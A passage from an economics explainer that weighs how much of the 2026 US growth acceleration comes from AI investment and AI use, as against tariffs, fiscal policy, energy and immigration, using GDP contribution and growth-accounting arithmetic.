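| Larger deficit | Up, then fading | Up, then fading | Up | Up |
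| Deregulation | Up slowly | Unclear | Down slightly | Up slightly |
| Tariffs | Down | Down | Up for a year or two | Unclear |
| Immigration restrictions | Down | Down | Unclear | Down slightly over time |
| Interest-rate cuts | Up after a delay | Up after a delay | Up | Down |
| Energy shock | Down slightly | Down slightly | Up sharply | Up |
| New businesses | Up slowly | Up slowly | Down slightly | Little change |
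| Building for AI | Up | Up slightly | Up | Up |
| Using AI at work | Up | Flat or down | Down | Up over time |

The same causes also differ in where their effects appear.

| Cause | Investment | Imports | First industries to move | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensing | Up, most for long-lived equipment | Up | Machinery makers | Little change |
| Larger deficit | Housing down as rates rise | Up | Shops, restaurants | Little change |
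| Deregulation | Up in regulated industries | Little change | Energy, banking | Little change |
| Tariffs | Down, except chips and servers | Up beforehand, then down | Users of imported parts | Exporters to the US slow |
| Immigration restrictions | Housing down | Down slightly | Farming, construction, hospitality | Little change |
| Interest-rate cuts | Housing up first | Up | Home building, cars | Little change |
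| Energy shock | Drilling up, other projects delayed | Little change | Airlines, trucking, chemicals | Energy importers slow |
| New businesses | Small equipment and software up | Little change | Online retail, services | Little change |
| Building for AI | Computers and data centres up, housing down | Up sharply | Chips, power, construction | Chip exporters speed up |
| Using AI at work | Software up | Little change | Software, finance | Other adopters speed up |

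Higher long-term interest rates do little to separate the causes, because both AI-driven productivity growth and rising public debt could produce them. When companies expect faster growth, they want to borrow and invest more, and households expecting higher incomes save less. In CBO's method, a lasting increase of 0.1 percentage points in annual TFP growth eventually raises the economy's underlying interest rate by about 0.25 points. Federal debt would have to rise by about 16% of GDP to have the same effect. According to the think tank AEI, CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 points to productivity growth.

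Evidence from other countries is more helpful. Federal Reserve staff noted in June that high-income Asian economies were growing strongly on exports of high-tech goods for the AI buildout, while the war was weighing on Europe and poorer parts of Asia, according to Kitco News' *FOMC minutes show a Fed united on rates and communications* (2026). The predicted effects of the AI buildout and of higher energy prices are therefore both visible abroad. The Bank of Canada's *Global economy* (2026) also lists AI investment, particularly in the United States and China, among the things supporting world growth. A US tax law or US deregulation would not explain much of this pattern.

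### Testing the inflation rule on 2026

Growth and inflation both rose in 2026, which by the rule indicates a rise in demand. Twelve-month consumer price inflation rose from 3.4% in August to 3.8% in October.

However, Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, reported that consumer price inflation fell from an annual rate of 5% in the second quarter to 2.1% in the third, just as growth sped up. That combination looks like a gain in capacity. The 12-month rate stayed high partly because it still includes the spring jump in energy prices, and will until spring 2027.

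CBO's January forecast is a better benchmark than the previous quarter. CBO completed it in early December 2025, when it knew about the tax law, the tariffs and the immigration restrictions, but not the war.

| Annual rate, % | Q2 forecast | Q2 actual | Q3 forecast | Q3 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Consumer price inflation | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

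In the second quarter, growth was close to forecast, but inflation was far above forecast, almost entirely because of energy. Official figures at the time put inflation at 5.3%, and Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026) quotes CBO's estimate that energy added 2.3 percentage points. An energy shock alone should have lowered growth, so something else was probably holding it up.

In the third quarter, growth was 2.2 points above the forecast and inflation was 0.5 points below it. The policies CBO already knew about can explain this only if it misjudged their size or timing. In the small model above, these two surprises imply 1.7 points of extra demand plus either a capacity gain of 3.2 points or a fall in costs of 1.6 points. These estimates are only illustrative because the coefficients are invented, but no other choice of coefficients would make it possible to distinguish a capacity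 gain from a fall in costs using output and inflation alone.

Costs probably fell for part of the summer. Oil had dropped from its spring peak, and food and energy together were holding total inflation below core inflation. That leaves a small surprise of 0.2 points in core inflation, which could come from AI-driven capacity or from the fading effect of tariffs.

Imports also weaken the test. In the October release, trade subtracted 3.3 points from third-quarter growth as imports surged. A company that buys servers from Taiwan adds to American demand without straining American factories, so a spending boom can be strong without raising prices much at home. Demand also tends to affect prices with a delay, which may be why inflation has since picked up. Prices rose 0.5% in September alone, although Warsh also reported another rise in energy costs.

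More detailed data help a little. The St. Louis Fed's *PCE Inflation* analysis regularly divides consumer inflation into the parts due to unexpected shifts in demand and supply. But a favourable supply shift could come from cheaper oil, fading tariffs or AI.

### How the causes affect one another

Expensing lowers the cost of data centres, since most of what goes inside them is equipment. A saving of about 3% on servers would not create the AI boom, but it applies to a very large amount of spending. Tariff exemptions work in the same direction. If a 10% tariff applies to imported machine tools but not to servers, a factory owner pays $1.1 million for $1 million worth of tools, while a cloud company pays $1 million for $1 million worth of servers. Trade policy therefore raises AI's share of investment even if it lowers the total.

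AI also affects interest rates and inflation, which economists usually attribute to policy. Companies building data centres borrow heavily and compete with other borrowers for funds. Yields on Treasury bonds maturing in two to ten years rose by about 0.35 points in the weeks before the Federal Reserve's September meeting, and its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) list AI debt among several possible reasons. Reuters' *Fed report cites 'stepped-up' inflation due to tariffs, Iran war, AI buildout* (2026) reports that AI building also contributed to the inflation the Federal Reserve is trying to reduce. Higher rates then hurt housing, whose share of GDP has been falling. Total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, as Alisdair McKay told the Minneapolis Fed. Crediting AI with the data centres while blaming the Federal Reserve for the lost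 homes would therefore overstate what AI added.

Tariffs and immigration restrictions reduce growth. In September 2025 CBO judged that their effect that year outweighed the boost from the tax law, according to The Fiscal Times' *Trump's Tariffs, Immigration Crackdown Will Weigh on the Economy, CBO Says* (2025). If they were still reducing growth in 2026, AI's contribution could exceed the whole acceleration.

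Whether a harmful policy slowed growth depends on the period, because a constant obstacle does not keep slowing growth. If tariffs reduce output by 0.4% during 2025 and then do no further damage, they lower growth by 0.4 points in 2025 and by nothing in 2026. Growth therefore speeds up by 0.4 points, and tariffs count as a positive cause of the acceleration from 2025 to 2026 even though output is permanently lower. Immigration restrictions can keep reducing growth for longer, since the labour force grows more slowly each year. The budget group CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* notes that tariffs took effect before the tax cuts, and that this order lowered growth in 2025 and supported it in 2026.

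### Causes that leave nearly the same pattern

Some causes are fairly easy to tell apart. Higher energy costs raise prices worldwide, and immigration restrictions reduce hours worked in particular industries. Other causes look almost identical in national totals.

AI and tariffs can both raise output per hour while hours stay flat. Boston Fed researchers found that industries facing higher tariff costs in 2025 kept output steady while cutting hours, so their productivity grew faster. An economist looking at the national figures could easily credit that gain to AI. Comparing industries could separate the two causes, since a furniture maker that depends on imported parts may use little AI, while a law firm may use a lot of AI and import almost nothing. But some manufacturers may have bought AI tools because tariffs raised their costs, in which case both causes contributed to the gain.

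The AI buildout and the expensing tax break both raise investment, imports and interest rates. The type of equipment firms buy helps somewhat to tell them apart, as does comparison with countries that lack the tax break. Warsh reported in October that high-tech investment was leading but that other categories were also picking up. Either expensing or strong consumer demand would produce that broader growth.

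Shareholders spending their AI gains and households spending their tax cuts look even more alike in the data, because both raise consumption, inflation and imports. Separating them requires data on which households spent more. The tax cuts alone do not fit the timing especially well. Household spending barely grew in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Summary* (2026), then grew at a 3.8% rate in each of the next two quarters.

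AI, deregulation and new businesses could each raise capacity slowly, and all three should hold inflation down, so prices in individual industries may be more informative than the national rate. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports that producer price inflation has fallen in industries with unusually strong productivity growth, relative to other industries. If AI is adding capacity, prices should be rising more slowly in the industries that use it most, even in a year when oil is pushing up prices everywhere.

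## Counting AI spending in GDP

The easiest effect of AI to measure is the money companies spend on it, because the national accounts record most of that spending. GDP is a sum of spending categories, and each category contributes roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate to overall growth. If a category makes up 5% of GDP and grows by 10%, it adds half a percentage point to GDP growth.

Annual rates need a little more care. Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, use a formula that is approximately:

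contribution = s × 4 × g

Here *s* is the category's share of GDP in the previous quarter and *g* is its inflation-adjusted growth during the quarter. The full formula also includes a correction for compounding, which was only about 0.07 points across the whole economy in the third quarter of 2026.

In the October release, information processing equipment, which includes servers, office computers and communications gear, grew at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter, or 8.3% over three months. Four times 8.3% is 33%, so if the category was 2.2% of GDP, it added about 0.7 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. Multiplying the share by the compounded rate of 37.4% would give 0.8 points, so that shortcut overstates the contribution of fast-growing categories.

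### Why imports come off

GDP measures what the United States produces, but its investment component includes equipment made abroad. When a company buys a $1 million server from Mexico, the accounts add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million as an import to remove the foreign production, so GDP does not change.

Estimates of how imports affected growth are therefore easy to misread. According to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth. The economy would not have grown 1.5 points faster without those imports, because most of the same equipment is also added elsewhere in GDP.

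The amount subtracted from GDP for AI-related imports has grown with the buildout. These products rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to Minneapolis Fed research cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The semiconductors, computers, parts and telecoms equipment on Euler's list made up 28% of imports in the third quarter of 2026, though that list may not exactly match the Minneapolis Fed's.

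### The third quarter of 2026

The October release put software growth at 9.6%, and the November release implies a much higher figure. 牛 (2026) reports in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* that investment in intellectual property added 5.2 points to business investment growth, and that software accounted for about 65% of that, or 3.4 points. Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so software added nearly 0.5 points to GDP growth. If software is about 2.4% of GDP, it must have grown by roughly 20%, twice the October figure. Lower estimates of software prices explain part of the change.

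Equipment and software together contributed about 1.2 points of the 4.3% growth. The equipment figure is from October, but the November release raised growth in all business equipment by only 0.9 points, so the update matters little to this total.

In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn subtracts imports of computers, parts and semiconductors from investment in computers and software. The November release raised both, and he finds that they roughly cancel. With Euler's wider list of imports, the net contribution is slightly negative, at 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 points.

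In the hardware part of that sum, equipment added 0.7 points and imports subtracted 1.5, for a total of −0.8, but buying foreign servers does not reduce American production. At least 0.8 points' worth of the imports must have gone to uses that the equipment line does not cover, such as warehouse stock, chips that factories build into other products, or laptops bought by households.

Attributing the acceleration requires a comparison with the second quarter. An earlier Econbrowser post by Chinn, *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), found that AI investment and imports had roughly cancelled in recent quarters except the second, when investment apparently grew more than imports. If so, the net AI contribution fell between the two quarters while GDP growth nearly doubled. Software investment did grow faster, but the rise in growth of all intellectual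 property investment, from about 9% to 13.6%, accounts for only about 0.2 points of the 2.1-point acceleration.

In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton found that in the October release, the biggest change from the second quarter was in inventories. Whether the acceleration can be attributed to AI therefore depends partly on what companies were stockpiling.

### What to include

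The national accounts have no line for AI, so an analyst has to choose which categories to count. The table applies several choices to the third quarter. The results are rough and combine October figures for equipment and inventories with November figures for the rest.

| What the count includes | Contribution to growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Information processing equipment and all software | 1.2 |
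| Equipment, and only software growth above an 8% trend | 1.0 |
| Equipment and all software, minus AI imports | −0.3 |
| Equipment and all software, minus 60% of AI imports | 0.3 |
| Equipment, software and all business construction, minus AI imports | 0.0 |
| Equipment, software, construction and a third of the inventory rise, minus AI imports | 0.5 |
| All of the above, plus 0.2 for chips missing from investment | 0.7 |

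**Software.** Companies were buying more software every year before ChatGPT, so counting all software spending as AI would include payroll systems and accounting packages. Soto and colleagues describe an alternative that extends the pre-2023 trend and counts only the spending above it as AI. The 8% trend in the table is an assumption. With 20% growth, this method attributes about 0.3 points to AI. With October's figure of 9.6%, it would have attributed almost nothing, so the revision matters more than the choice of trend. The method becomes less reliable each year as other factors move software spending away from its earlier trend.

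**Which imports to subtract.** Some imported computers go to households and are not counted in business investment. Soto and colleagues therefore multiply the import subtraction by the share of capital goods in combined imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, a subtraction of 1.5 points would become 0.9. But the share describes imports in general. When servers for data centres drive the surge, nearly all the extra imports are capital goods, so the scaled-down subtraction is too small.

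Chinn's comparison leaves out data-centre buildings and power stations, which American workers build. All business construction, including offices and factories unrelated to AI, added about 0.25 percentage points to growth in the third quarter. Soto and colleagues do count data centres and power facilities. By their method, AI investment added 0.75 points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving a net contribution of 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, investment added about 1.18 points and imports subtracted 0.45, leaving 0.73. Most of the increase in the net contribution came from higher investment, and the rest came from the smaller subtraction for imports.

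Inventories added 1.6 points to growth in the October release, nearly half the total (Lichtenberg 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*). Wholesalers and manufacturers accounted for most of the rise. Kommersant links the surge in AI imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, such as wafers, due on 4 December. A company that stocks up on $10 billion of imported hardware adds $10 billion to both inventories and imports, so GDP does not change. A count that subtracts the imports but ignores the inventories would show AI reducing GDP by $10 billion. The one-third share in the table is a guess, but the true share is probably above zero.

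Goldman Sachs argued in 2025 that official statistics leave out much AI spending because BEA treats semiconductors as inputs to other products. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* quotes the bank's explanation that chips count towards final demand only when those products are sold. This works for a chip inside a laptop, but when a cloud company buys chips and installs them in its own servers, no finished product is sold, and the accounts can record the import without the matching investment. Goldman estimated that AI had added $160 billion to real activity since 2022, of which official GDP included only $45 billion, according to Fortune (2025). That is about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.1 in the official figures.

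Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates a gap of the same size. It puts AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at 0.4 points as measured and 0.6 with better measurement, and the table uses the difference of about 0.2 points a year. The size of the error probably varies by quarter. Lichtenberg also reports that BEA based its third-quarter equipment estimate mainly on import data, so an error in those data would affect both investment and imports and largely cancel out in GDP.

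Data centres also add to GDP once they are running. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If a household, a government or a foreign customer buys the service, the sale counts directly in GDP. If a car maker buys it, the service is an input and counts only as part of the value of the cars. Counting output by industry captures some of this activity. By that measure, technology industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to growth in the first two quarters of 2025, slightly more than the 0.3 and 0.6 points the paper calculates from investment minus imports.

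Assuming imported hardware adds nothing to GDP, a reasonable range for AI spending's contribution to growth in the third quarter of 2026 is about 0.3 to 0.75 percentage points. The low end counts only above-trend software, and the high end counts all software and all business construction. The hardware includes some American value, such as the design work on Nvidia's chips, which would raise both figures.

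### The dispute over 2025

These choices caused a public argument about growth in 2025. On 27 September, Jason Furman posted a calculation that information processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of the year (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Growth averaged about 1.6% in the data available then, so the two categories added about 1.5 percentage points and everything else added 0.1.

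Renaissance Macro Research estimated in August that data-centre construction and equipment had added more to GDP growth that year than consumer spending. JP Morgan estimated that AI investment had contributed 1.1 percentage points.

Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to 2025 growth (Gizmodo) because most AI equipment is imported (Futurism). Carpinelli and colleagues reached an intermediate estimate. In the first quarter of 2025, business investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104% and computer imports at 236%. Technology investment added more than one percentage point to growth that quarter before subtracting imports, and about 0.3 points after. Over the first nine months, it added an average of about 0.4 points after imports, or a fifth of GDP growth, which matches Morningstar's figure for the year.

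Furman and Hatzius could both be right because Furman measured how much American spending on these categories rose, while Hatzius measured how much of that spending became American production.

The estimate also depends on which categories of spending are counted. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, a St. Louis Fed study, Rubinton and Patro (2026) counted AI-related investment through the third quarter of 2025. Gizmodo reports their result as 39% of growth.

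Furman's 92% was also sensitive to revisions because it divided by a small number. BEA now puts growth in the first half of 2025 at about 2%, so the same 1.5 points would be closer to 70%. In the first quarter, the early data showed GDP shrinking, and a share of negative growth has no useful meaning. Contributions are safer to report in percentage points than as shares of growth.

### Growth without the boom

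These sums don't measure how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Furman made this point about his own figure, reasoning that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, making up for perhaps half of the growth lost. On that rough guess, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been about 0.9% without AI, rather than 0.1%.

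Subtracting imports from AI spending gives a better estimate of how much lower GDP would have been without that spending, because US companies would not have bought the imported servers and American factories would have lost little. But the estimate still assumes that consumers, builders and the Federal Reserve would have behaved the same way.

A year later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy, to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. In the simulation, the buildout alone raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and higher interest rates held back housing and other investment. Adding the rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points. By comparison, a contribution of 1.2 points to annualized growth raises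 GDP by 0.3% in a single quarter, as much as the whole buildout did in the simulation. Furman cautions that these results come from one model and leave out any productivity gains.

Economists at the University of Hawaiʻi also concluded that without the AI boom, the US would be growing more slowly but would not be in recession, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026).

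The effect of share prices is harder to estimate. Chinn cites research by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. He calculates that if household wealth stopped growing in real terms, GDP growth would fall by about two thirds of a percentage point. This is larger than the effect in Furman's simulation, but it covers all household wealth, including homes and shares in companies that have little to do with AI. Counts of AI investment leave out both effects, because GDP statistics record shareholders' extra spending as ordinary consumption.

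Counting AI spending therefore measures AI's contribution to demand in a particular quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, AI investment added about 1.2 percentage points to the growth of American spending, and foreign suppliers met much of that demand. This contribution to growth will disappear once AI spending levels off. Goldman's economists wrote in late October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom". The count would be the same if the new data centres stood empty, so it cannot show whether AI has made anyone more productive.

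## Growth accounting: measuring AI's part in productivity

A data centre helps produce output for years after the spending on it has stopped adding to GDP growth. Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much such equipment and better ways of working raise output per hour. The method assigns part of the growth in output per hour to capital deepening (workers have more equipment), part to labour quality (the workforce is more skilled or experienced) and the rest to total factor productivity (TFP).

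### The equation

Take an economy with two types of capital, AI equipment and everything else. Let *y* be the growth rate of output, *h* of hours worked, *k₁* of AI equipment, *k₂* of other capital, *q* of labour quality and *a* of TFP. Then:

y = s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + v(h + q) + a

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the shares of income that the two types of capital earn, and *v* is the share that workers earn. Income shares can serve as weights if markets are competitive. If an oven rents for $100 a week, a competitive bakery keeps renting ovens until the last one adds only $100 worth of bread a week. Renting 1% more ovens therefore adds bread worth 1% of what the ovens earn. If they earn 40% of the bakery's income, output rises by 0.4%.

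The method also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Under both assumptions, workers and owners of capital together receive all the income, so s₁ + s₂ + v = 1. Subtracting *h* from both sides then gives growth in output per hour:

y − h = s₁(k₁ − h) + s₂(k₂ − h) + vq + a

The terms in brackets are capital deepening for each type of capital, *vq* is the contribution of labour quality, and *a* is TFP growth. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the results for private nonfarm business, in percentage points a year. The parts may not sum exactly because of rounding.

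| | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Capital deepening | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labour quality | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

In 2025, capital per hour grew by 2.3% and capital earned about 39% of income, so capital deepening contributed 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. Productivity growth rose by 0.7 points between the two business cycles, and total factor productivity accounts for about 0.4 points of that rise and capital deepening for about 0.2.

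Neither assumption holds exactly. If a tenth of all income is monopoly profit and statisticians count it as income from capital, they give capital too much weight, about 39% in 2025 instead of 32%. With the lower weight, capital deepening would contribute about 0.7 points, and TFP growth would be about 0.1 points higher.

Errors in measured hours can also distort productivity growth. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) points out that state unemployment insurance records, which BLS uses to correct its job counts, omit unauthorised immigrants. If BLS understated annual growth in hours by 0.3 percentage points, it would overstate annual labour productivity growth by 0.3 points and TFP growth by about 0.2 points.

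### Why capital deepening can rise without a boom

In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (RAND, 2025), Sytsma found that capital deepening contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the 2010s and 0.9 points since 2023. The increase looks like the effect of the AI buildout, but Luck found in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that growth in capital had slowed.

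Both can be right, because capital deepening is growth in capital minus growth in hours. Luck calculates that growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points a year from its 2013–2019 pace. Capital earns 39% of income, so that slowdown alone adds about 0.5 points to capital deepening's contribution to productivity growth. Slow hiring could have produced most of the increase Sytsma found without any extra servers.

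The same arithmetic weakens another argument that AI is raising productivity. San Francisco Fed economists suggest that labour productivity has outpaced TFP because AI investment is giving workers better tools. That may be part of the reason, but capital per hour also rises when a firm keeps its old computers and stops hiring. To identify AI's contribution, an analyst needs to know how fast the stock of AI equipment has grown.

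### Three places where AI can appear

**AI capital.** If AI equipment earns 1% of income and its stock grows by 40% a year while hours stay flat, it adds 0.01 × 40, or 0.4 percentage points, to productivity growth. BLS's exact method uses logarithmic growth rates and averages the income share over two years. Growth of 40% is about 34% in logarithmic terms, so if the share rises from 1% to 1.3%, that method gives 1.15% × 34, or 0.39 points.

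These figures are close to the scale of the actual buildout. GDP is about $33 trillion and nonfarm business produces roughly three quarters of it, so 1% of the sector's income is about $250 billion a year. If servers lose a quarter of their value each year and investors need a 10% return, every $100 of servers must earn $35 a year. Equipment earning $250 billion would then be worth about $700 billion. To replace worn-out machines and expand that stock by 40% in a year, companies would have to invest about $455 billion.

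The five technology companies in the Minneapolis Fed's figures invested $200 billion in 2024 and could invest $1 trillion in 2027. If their investment grew at a constant rate between those years, it would reach about $585 billion in 2026, including spending on buildings, foreign sites and warehouses. If half of that went into AI equipment in the United States, and the stock of that equipment still grew by 40%, AI capital would contribute roughly 0.25 percentage points to growth. Investment by smaller companies would add to this.

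Official figures lag, so they do not yet show such a contribution. In an account compiled with BLS, BEA (2026) estimates that computer hardware's contribution to GDP growth fell from 0.13 percentage points a year in 1997–2021 to 0.04 in 2021–2024, while software's rose from 0.19 to 0.29. Their combined contribution was 0.32 points in the first period and 0.33 in the second, so together they did not speed up growth through 2024.

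For 2025, BLS has so far divided capital into six classes instead of 90, so servers are in the same class as lorries and machine tools. Because servers wear out quickly, a dollar's worth of them has to earn more each year than a dollar's worth of longer-lived machinery. The preliminary 2025 figure therefore probably gives a surge in servers too little weight.

The method also assumes that new equipment is useful. BLS cannot observe what a company's own servers earn, so it assumes that all the assets in an industry earn the same rate of return. If companies overbuilt and the servers in the example stood idle, BLS would still record 0.4 points of capital deepening. Output would not have risen, so measured TFP growth would be 0.4 points lower.

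**TFP in the industries that make AI and chips.** When an AI company learns to produce a better model with the same staff and computers, TFP rises in its own industry. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, call this the production effect, and they call capital deepening among customers the use effect. For software, they estimate that the two effects together supplied half of the 2% average productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 and half of the 1.2-point acceleration from the 2012 to 2017 pace. The estimate covers all software, including accounting packages, so it is an upper limit on the contribution of software-based AI.

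Much of the production effect from chips occurs outside the United States. If a Taiwanese factory makes better chips at the same cost, the efficiency gain counts toward Taiwan's productivity. In American statistics, the better chips appear as additional capital if the price index reflects their quality.

AI can raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the industries that use it. A law firm that drafts contracts faster with a chatbot produces more with the same lawyers and offices. After statisticians subtract the cost of the subscription, the remaining gain is TFP in legal services. BEA notes that some AI reaches firms inside ordinary software purchases, so its effects may appear first in TFP. Of the 11 industries that BEA classes as AI-intensive, nine had faster TFP growth than the whole economy from 2021 to 2024, though BEA does not claim that AI caused this.

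The split of total factor productivity (TFP) growth between AI makers and users depends on price statistics. Suppose a chatbot becomes twice as useful and its price stays the same. If statisticians record a fall in its quality-adjusted price, the gain appears as TFP growth in the AI industry. If they miss the improvement, the gain appears as TFP growth in the businesses that use the chatbot, such as law firms. The national total is the same either way, as long as the customers are American businesses.

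Sytsma suggests that AI could also raise labour quality, citing a study in which an AI assistant made less experienced customer service workers 34% more productive. But BLS measures labour quality by workers' age, education and sex, so it counts such gains as TFP. A rise in measured labour quality means that the workforce has become older or better educated, perhaps because firms are hiring fewer beginners or because immigration enforcement has removed less-educated workers.

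### Hulten's theorem

Economists need weights to add up productivity gains in different industries. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that in a competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises national TFP by that gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If power companies' sales equal 3% of GDP and they become 10% more productive, national TFP rises by 0.3%. The weight uses total sales because cheaper power also lowers costs for the businesses that buy it.

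A small industry can add a lot to US productivity growth if its own productivity rises quickly. BEA calculates that computer and electronics makers supplied more than a quarter of US TFP growth from 1997 to 2024 with only about 1.5% of the economy's value added. They contributed 0.17 points a year, so if their sales were 2.5% of GDP, their productivity must have grown by almost 7% a year. AI companies could have a similar effect if their costs fall fast enough. Chipmaking has not obviously had such an effect lately, since manufacturing as a whole subtracted 0.05 points a year from TFP growth between 2021 and 2024.

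The theorem also applies to tasks. The economy-wide productivity gain is roughly the share of all costs spent on tasks that AI performs or assists, multiplied by the fraction of those costs that AI saves.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with about 20% of tasks exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested savings of about 27% of labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% after ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. Bontadini and colleagues cite a figure of 0.12 points a year for labour productivity, which is larger because firms also invest in more capital. They contrast it with estimates as high as 3.5 points.

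### The calculation with 2026 data

Acemoglu had to predict adoption, which surveys now measure. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) asked workers how much time generative AI saved them. Users reported saving 5.4% of their hours in November 2024, or 1.4% of hours across all workers, including non-users. Bick, Blandin and Deming's later survey series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, shows the figure for all workers rising from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later.

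If workers spend the saved time producing more, saving 2.16% of hours is equivalent to having about 2.2% more labour. Labour earns about 60% of income, so TFP would be about 1.3% higher. That is twice Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. In the researchers' own model, saving 1.4% of hours raised productivity by 1.1%. The same ratio would give a gain of 1.7% in early 2026.

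The survey results also show where Acemoglu's estimate went wrong. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports that workers in information services used generative AI for 14% of their hours and saved 2.6% of their hours, or nearly a fifth of the time they spent using it. If workers in every industry save a fifth of the time they spend using AI, a saving of 2.16% means that they used it for about 11% of their hours. A fifth of labour costs is about 12% of total costs, and 11% × 12% is again 1.3%. The savings per task are slightly smaller than Acemoglu assumed, but AI has already spread to more than twice the share of work he expected by 2034.

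Time savings contribute to growth only when they increase, and in the latest year they increased by 0.54% of all hours. By the same arithmetic, that increase would add between 0.3 and 0.4 points to productivity growth. Adding the 0.25 points from AI capital would overstate the total, because workers save time by using the new servers and the two contributions partly overlap. Even so, AI could account for half or more of the gap between the latest year's productivity growth of 2.1% and the old pace of 1.5%.

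However, workers' estimates of the time they save may be unreliable. Sytsma cites a 2025 study in which AI slowed down experienced software developers who believed it had made them faster, though the tools have improved greatly since. Workers may also spend the saved time on longer breaks, in which case output does not rise. On the other hand, the survey leaves out work that AI agents do without taking up workers' time, and it counts an hour saved by an engineer the same as one saved by a clerk, although the engineer's hour is worth more.

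Other estimates of task savings vary widely. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* used the company's own model, Claude, to estimate how much time AI saves on each task, and calculated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for ten years. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the difference from Acemoglu's estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed saving per task, because the other inputs are nearly the same. Anthropic later cut its forecast roughly in half after examining how often Claude succeeded at its tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

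Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works less well for large gains. Suppose a task takes up 10% of a company's costs and AI halves them. Total costs fall by 5%, as the theorem implies. If the company needs the same amount of the task as before, the task now takes up 5.3% of costs, and halving them again saves just 2.6%. Tasks that AI cannot speed up then become bottlenecks. If cheaper software instead leads companies to order much more of it, programming can keep or increase its share of costs.

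### Removing the effect of working harder

Utilisation-adjusted TFP uses a correction that Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball developed in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). Fernald adapted it for quarterly data in *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity* (2012), and the San Francisco Fed publishes the results.

When a furniture factory gets a sudden rush of orders, it may lengthen shifts, work its staff harder and run its machines into the evening. Nobody records effort, but payroll records show hours, which tend to rise along with effort and machine use. Economists therefore estimated how much extra output each industry typically produces, beyond what its measured inputs explain, when hours per worker rise. To avoid confusing higher demand with better technology, they used periods when demand changed for reasons unrelated to technology,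 such as oil prices or military spending.

If a factory's working hours lengthen by 1%, and this usually comes with 1.5% more output from effort and machine time, its utilisation has risen by 1.5%. If its measured TFP grew by 2% over the same period, its utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.5%.

Adjusting for utilisation makes a large difference in 2026. In the August update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, TFP grew by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter, but utilisation rose by about 1.5%, so utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%.

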